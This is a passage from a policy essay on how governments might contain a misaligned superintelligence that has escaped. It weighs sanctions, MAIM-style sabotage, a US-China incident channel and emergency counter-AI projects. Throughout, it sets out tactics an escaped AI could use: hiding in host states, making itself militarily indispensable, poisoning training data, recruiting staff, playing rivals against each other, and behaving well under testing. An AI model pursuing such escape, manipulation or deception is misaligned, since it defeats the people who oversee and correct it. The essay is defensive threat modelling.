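LockBit's important members were people in Russia, who could replace servers they lost abroad. An AI differs because its copies run on the machines themselves, so police who seize the machines also remove the copies. But if enough copies are running in a refuge, they can rent new servers abroad after each raid, as LockBit did. A search that ignores the refuge could then go on for years.

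A misaligned superintelligence might also plan to overthrow its host, which a gang does not. That risk should make governments less willing to tolerate the AI, if they believe the risk is real. The AI could encourage them to doubt it by behaving impeccably inside their borders, much as the gangs avoid Russian victims.

### Threatening or attacking a refuge

Sanctions would probably work best against a government that merely tolerates the AI, because it gains little from the AI and so has little reason to endure them. They would be less effective against a government that allied with the AI and expected its help in getting rich or winning a war. Under a chip embargo, the chips already in the country would keep working for years, but the embargo could stop the AI from growing much there.

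The best-known plan for using force against AI projects aims to prevent development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would not let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. It would threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert operations and escalating to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat would discourage reckless projects and push states towards inspections.

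Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a rival's project before it became dangerous, rather than rely on the threat of retaliation as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They think MAIM is feasible because advanced AI needs expensive data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most laboratories have poor security.

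MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives one researcher's personal view, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Among other things, the threatening state needs a clear limit that its rival can't cross unnoticed, and a response strong enough to outweigh what the rival would gain. The researcher doubts that MAIM provides either. Hendrycks has suggested a limit on thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, but a company could approach that limit so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. States would also need inspections to know when someone had crossed it, yet MAIM relies on the threat of an attack to get those inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly objects that states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence.

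Sabotage might also only slow a project down. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI's essay, and AI chips that belong to many organisations would be harder to hit all at once. In exercises its author has seen, America and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued. The threat might then have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

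Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. They also think that limits can be somewhat vague. America has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the limit.

Before an escape, a state can meet a rival's demand by holding off on something, such as starting a training run. Afterwards, a state sheltering the AI would have to give it up and let foreigners check that it had. The strategist Thomas Schelling called using threats to force another side to act compellence, and thought it generally harder than deterrence because the other side has to be seen giving in. The AI also need not be in one of the large, hot data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. It could run on 300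 small clusters in ordinary office buildings, and bombing would do little to stop it there.

The objection that sabotage only causes delay is weaker after an escape, because even a few weeks' delay could help if other governments were about to finish closing the AI's sites elsewhere. The delay probably wouldn't justify the attack if it made the sheltering state stop negotiating.

Whether a threat works also depends on what the host gains from the AI. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage adds little incentive to give it up. A state that merely tolerated an escaped AI would lose much less by giving it up, so a modest threat might be enough. A state in an active alliance with the AI would face the choice that Rehman and colleagues describe, and would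 have even less reason to give in if it believed that only the AI protected it from its enemies.

A nuclear-armed state that sheltered the AI would be very hard to attack. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with enormous economic and military advantages from AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. The same should be true of a coalition that wanted to seize the sheltering state's data centres. America and China, which have the most chips, are both nuclear powers, so nobody could force them to shut those chips down.

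*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that the risk of escalation would depend on how much a state's military relied on the AI under attack. An escaped AI would therefore have a reason to make itself indispensable to its host's military, for example by running its air defences. An attack on the AI's data centre would then look like the start of a war, even if the attackers said it wasn't.

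Other countries could use rewards as well as threats, offering the host state hospitals, debt relief or a share of safe AI computing. The offer wouldn't have to match everything the AI promised, because the host might doubt that the AI would deliver. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly includes rewards among the ways to avert attacks on AI projects.

### The incident channel between America and China

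America and China have most of the chips and neither can safely coerce the other, so a good deal depends on whether they would cooperate. They now have the beginnings of an arrangement. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

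The channel seems to be meant partly for escaped agents. Arab 48 (2026) reports that before the summit the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Chan is right, an AI that was quietly renting servers might not trigger an alert.

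By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks both countries first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other.

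A faster message would save little time unless the two governments had also agreed on how to respond to it, as in the earlier illustration. But a government that had received a prompt, detailed warning through the channel couldn't easily claim later that it hadn't known.

By warning its main rival, the country where the AI came from would admit a dangerous failure and reveal that a valuable model was loose and might be worth capturing. Triolo expects the warning channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

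Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even using the phrase was a change, because he had rejected new guardrails in September.

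The rivalry continued throughout. The new American chip restrictions came three days before the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to as much as the relationship would allow.

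### Whether a shared threat would unite rivals

An escape would arguably give America and China less reason to compete over AI. They compete because each thinks it could benefit from having the better AI, but neither benefits from an AI that obeys nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have good reason to fear a project that might lose control of a superintelligence. Participants in RAND's exercise also favoured working with China against a rogue AI.

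The US and Chinese governments already say similar things about the danger. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an official Chinese account in which Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are only statements, but officials who have compared test results would find it easier to judge each other's evidence in an emergency.

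Enemies sometimes cooperate against a common danger, but not always. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated large amounts of vaccine, while Americans provided money and much of the leadership. The campaign succeeded after about twenty years. But when COVID-19 spread in 2020, the American and Chinese governments spent months blaming each other for it.

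Unlike a virus, an escaped AI could negotiate. It could secretly offer to help each of two rival governments defeat the other, and a government that refused would still have to worry that its rival had accepted.

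## Whether an emergency international project could build an AI to stop it

Rival governments that trusted each other could pool their chips, researchers and models to build a counter-AI, meaning an AI that finds, obstructs or defeats an escaped one. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests something similar as a "plan B". Non-profit laboratories independent of governments would work together on defences against rogue AIs, with no single point of failure and no concentration of power. These laboratories would start work before any escape, whereas an emergency project would start afterwards and have a lot to arrange before it could train anything.

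### What the project would need

The project would first need a great many computers that the escaped AI hasn't reached. CFG, a European think tank, calculated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Nobody could build that in an emergency, so governments would probably have to take over data centres that companies already run, disconnect them and reinstall the software on every machine.

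Some of the computing power that governments are now paying for would be poorly suited to an emergency project, because it would connect separate sites and each link would give the AI another way in. The European Union aims to invest €30 billion in AI computing, and ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes a group of companies that plans to link existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries.

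The project would also need a model to start from. The developer that lost control of the AI would still have its weights, but that model is known to be misaligned. Other companies' models might have the same fault, and older ones would be safer but weaker. Most governments have no frontier model of their own. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company had to disable it, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, points out that America's allies lost the model as a side effect of a domestic decision. Those allies might not want to rely on Washington for an AI to stop the loose one.

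The hardest requirement is a better alignment method than the one that has just failed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If he is right, the project lacks knowledge, which governments can't get by requisitioning chips. The escape would give researchers a real misaligned AI to study, which might help them find out what went wrong. But they would have weeks or months to turn what they learned into a working method, for a problem that researchers have failed to solve for years.

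Once it had a method, the project would have to train its AI, which takes months, and keep the escaped AI out during that time. The escaped AI could hack the project or persuade somebody on the staff to help it. It could also fill the internet with misleading text for the project to train on, so the researchers would be safer using only data from before the escape.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to keep an opponent out of a large project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and passed its design to the Soviet Union. He had come with the British delegation, and the Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. A project with thirty member states would have to rely on the security checks of every one of them.

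Suppose the project has 3,000 staff and lasts a year, and that in any month the AI has one chance in 10,000 of recruiting or tricking any particular person. The chance that it gets at least one is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.*

With 300 staff and three months, the chance is about 9 per cent. This favours a small, quick project, although a larger one could design its work so that no single person can do much harm.

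Finally, the members would have to agree on who controls the counter-AI. An AI that could defeat a superintelligence could probably also defeat an army, so each government would worry about the others getting control of it. They could require several governments to approve every major action, but waiting for approval would slow the counter-AI against an opponent that needs none. A tool that can only delete copies of one particular AI would give its owner much less power, so governments would probably find it easier to share.

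### Three kinds of counter-AI

The fastest option would be to adapt a frontier model that a company already runs. Engineers could train it further on records of the escaped AI's behaviour and use it to search networks, perhaps within weeks. But if the same company had trained both models in the same way, the two might share faults or even cooperate. Wijk and colleagues already faced a mild form of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack it had taken part in.

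Training a new general system would take longest. Researchers could use a better alignment method from the beginning, if they had one, and the new system might be clever enough to outwit the escaped AI. If the alignment failed, the new system would be as dangerous as the escaped one.

Narrow tools would each do one job and have little freedom to do anything else. Vermeer considers two of these alongside electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns. He thinks the tools are more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative.

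### Digital vermin and hunter-killers

Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. If they took half the power of every machine the AI was using, they would set the AI back by one doubling of its processing power. They would need to be good at hacking and able to change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's efforts to remove them. Vermeer isn't sure they could do that against a powerful AI.

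Ideally, digital vermin would also have an off switch, so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. Vermeer regards this as optional, because the AI might find and use the switch, and because people might be desperate enough to leave the cleanup for later. That cleanup could be considerable. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that was supposed to spread quietly across the early internet. It infected the same machines repeatedly until thousands of them were too slow to use. Digital vermin would be designed to do this, and they would slow down hospitals' computers along with the AI's.

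A "hunter-killer" would spread the same way, but look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A crude version appeared in 2003, when an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia. It removed another worm, Blaster, from the computers it infected, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster had used, and was programmed to delete itself the following year. But it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it spread through. Welchia also had an easier target than a hunter-killer would, because Blaster was a fixed program that didn't resist removal.

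Vermeer doubts that a hunter-killer AI could be both strong enough to defeat a rogue AI and restricted enough for people to control. Other AIs could supervise it, but the restrictions they impose might make it too slow to win. Byrnes warned that having to ask permission would also handicap it. A treaty could give that permission in advance, at least for machines in the countries that signed. The rogue AI might also capture the hunter-killer, which would have good hacking tools and perhaps a legal right to enter other people's computers.

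The hunter-killer would have a large advantage in computing power, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power a little at a time from well-defended machines. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided more computing power does make an AI more capable.

Gruetzemacher thinks hunter-killers and digital vermin would be more useful for clearing up after containment than for containment itself. Containment has to be quick, and neither tool can immediately cut the AI off from power, chips or networks. Once the AI could no longer spread freely, hunter-killers could search more slowly through the machines where copies might be hiding. Competition from digital vermin might help to reveal those copies.

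In one example, Vermeer suggests the opposite order, with governments releasing the hunter-killers first and then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survives. But the AI could then keep making copies while the hunter-killers work. After a shutdown, the hunter-killers couldn't travel over the network either, so engineers would have to install them site by site. That would be slow, but a hunter-killer that went wrong couldn't spread, which seems a good reason to prefer Gruetzemacher's order.

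### Catching up with a growing AI

In this invented example, an escaped AI doubles in capability every four months, and the project takes twelve months to finish a counter-AI. In that time the escaped AI doubles three times:

*2^(12 ÷ 4) = 2³ = 8.*

A counter-AI that would have matched the escaped AI on the first day would therefore be eight times too weak on the day it was ready. (Nobody can measure capability this neatly, but the calculation shows how delay adds up.) The gap depends on how long the project takes and how fast the AI grows:

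| Project | Time to finish | Gap if the AI doubles every 4 months | Gap if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing model | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Build narrow tools | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Train a new general system | 12 months | 8 times | 2 times |

Slowing the AI to one doubling a year would reduce the gap for a new general system from eight to two. Starting from an existing model would reduce it to 1.4, even if nobody slowed the AI. Chip restrictions and data-centre inspections can't defeat the AI by themselves, but by slowing it they could determine whether the project had any chance.

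The project could also make up some of the gap with more chips. Each GB200 superchip contains two AI chips, so CFG's 200,000 superchips would give the project 400,000 AI chips. If the escaped AI had 10,000, the project would have 40 times as many. But if an AI needs ten times the computing power to double its capability, 40 times the computing power would make it only about three times as capable, which isn't enough to overcome an eightfold gain.

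The escaped AI may not grow this fast. To become much more capable, it might have to build a successor, and it would face its own alignment problem because the successor might not share its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that escapes and goes into hiding because it considers building a successor too risky. The project would have much more time against an AI like that.

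A narrow tool also doesn't have to match the escaped AI at everything. It could recognise copies of the AI's weights on a disk, for example, even if it were worse than the AI at chess or diplomacy.

### How long such projects have taken

Twelve months would be fast for a joint project. The last column of this table shows how much an AI would gain if it doubled every four months for the whole period. No AI could keep that up for years, so the largest figures mainly show that the project would be too late to stop it.

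| Project | Period | Duration | The AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, until the first test | August 1942 to July 1945 | 35 months | About 430 times |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from the published genome to the first British approval | January to December 2020 | Nearly 11 months | About 6 times |
| Main training run of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model | 2024 | Under 2 months | Up to 1.4 times |
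| CERN, from first proposal to founding | 1949 to 1954 | Nearly 5 years | About 19,000 times |
| Intelsat's permanent agreements | 1969 to 1973 | About 4 years | About 4,000 times |

The Covid-19 vaccine is the most encouraging precedent, but it depended on earlier work. Researchers had studied related viruses for years, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of the genome's publication. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the following months. Similarly, training a counter-AI might take two months, and checking that it was safe might take much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after six months of work on its safety. Safety would also be harder to check in an AI than in a vaccine, because a misaligned AI might deliberately behave well during testing.

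The length of a training run understates how long it takes to build an AI, because it leaves out research, data preparation and building the data centre. An emergency project could borrow most of the research, data and data centres it needed from companies, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its own factories to enrich uranium and produce plutonium.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, shows how long the politics can take. According to Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in 1949. Eleven countries set up a provisional council in 1952, the organisation formally began in 1954, and its first particle accelerator started running only in 1957. The countries were friendly, their research had no military purpose, and nobody was trying to stop them.

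Intelsat, which ran the first international network of communications satellites, avoided the delay by starting under interim agreements. Its members signed these in August 1964 and launched their first satellite the following April. The permanent agreements took four years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Governments could start an emergency AI project on similarly temporary terms. However, they would have to agree at the outset on who commands the counter-AI, whereas a satellite project can settle how to share profits later.

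### Current proposals for joint projects

People have proposed many multinational AI projects, though mostly for purposes other than stopping a misaligned superintelligence. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five ideas that people call a "CERN for AI".

Some proposals would give one project a monopoly. MAGIC, proposed in 2023 and described in TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, would be the only institution in the world allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that most of the benefit of an international project would come from its monopoly and from keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

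Others want a group of smaller countries to catch up. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of what they call bridge powers could feasibly produce frontier models. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a project controlled by its member countries, which would at first be mainly European, with partners such as Britain and Canada. Leicht doubts that such countries are set up to compete at the frontier, and notes that even companies close to it are struggling.

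As a monopoly, MAGIC would already have the chips, the staff and an agreed chain of command in an emergency. But if the AI had escaped from MAGIC itself, nobody else would have a comparable model to start from. Bengio's network would have other laboratories to fall back on, but it would also have more sites to defend. It is the closest of these proposals to a counter-AI project, because countermeasures against rogue AIs are one of its main purposes.

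Governments have so far shown more interest in rules than in building anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for a body that could set standards, verify them and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. None of them came from America, China, Britain or France. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October, Canada's AI minister called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure AI as well as govern it.

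*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for inspectors instead of a joint laboratory, and says that political agreement can come before the technical details, as it did with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Inspectors would also help an emergency project, because they would know where the chips were.

Countries are also sorting themselves into rival groups. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes the American-led Pax Silica and the China-inspired World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has joined both, but the US State Department says that members of Pax Silica can't be trusted partners if they participate substantially in a competing project. In an emergency, two projects therefore seem more likely than one. Each would have about half the allies that a single project would, and some fear that the other side's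 counter-AI would turn on it.

*Appendix to a Safe Path* offers some hope that a clear demonstration of danger could produce the cooperation needed for an international alignment project. An escape would demonstrate the danger about as clearly as anything could, but the paper proposes demonstrating it safely, while researchers still have time to use what they learn.

### The danger of a second misaligned AI

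The main objection to an emergency project is that it might produce a second misaligned AI. Its developers would have the same limited understanding that led to the first, less time for testing, and leaders demanding results. They would then give the new AI enormous computing power and permission to break into machines all over the world.

Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of losing to the escaped AI, and a loyal counter-AI would halve this to 15 per cent. If the counter-AI has a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one means certain defeat, their chance of losing becomes

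*0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 49 per cent.*

The project would have done better not to build the AI. With these numbers, building it makes sense only if the chance that it is misaligned is below about 18 per cent.

But if people already have a 90 per cent chance of losing, and a loyal counter-AI would again halve that chance, they should accept up to an 82 per cent chance that the counter-AI is misaligned. Governments would therefore take the greatest risks when they felt most desperate, and they might misjudge how desperate their situation was. An escaped AI that expected a second misaligned AI to join it could exaggerate its strength to make them hurry.

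The reply is that people can do most of the work before an AI escapes. Bengio told the US Senate that preparing for dangerous AI means urgently advancing alignment research and building aligned AI systems to help protect people. Governments could keep a well-tested model in a disconnected data centre, decide who may use it, and practise using it. They would then only have to adapt it after an escape. Vermeer likewise wants more research now on ways to counter a rogue AI.

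Preparing a counter-AI in advance can shorten the tests, because researchers would have studied the model for months before the emergency. But they might still miss a fault, and the model could itself escape or be stolen before it was needed. It would also become outdated. If the capability of the best AIs doubled every four months, the newest ones would be 64 times as capable as a model that had sat in storage for two years, so governments would have to keep replacing it and test each replacement from the beginning.
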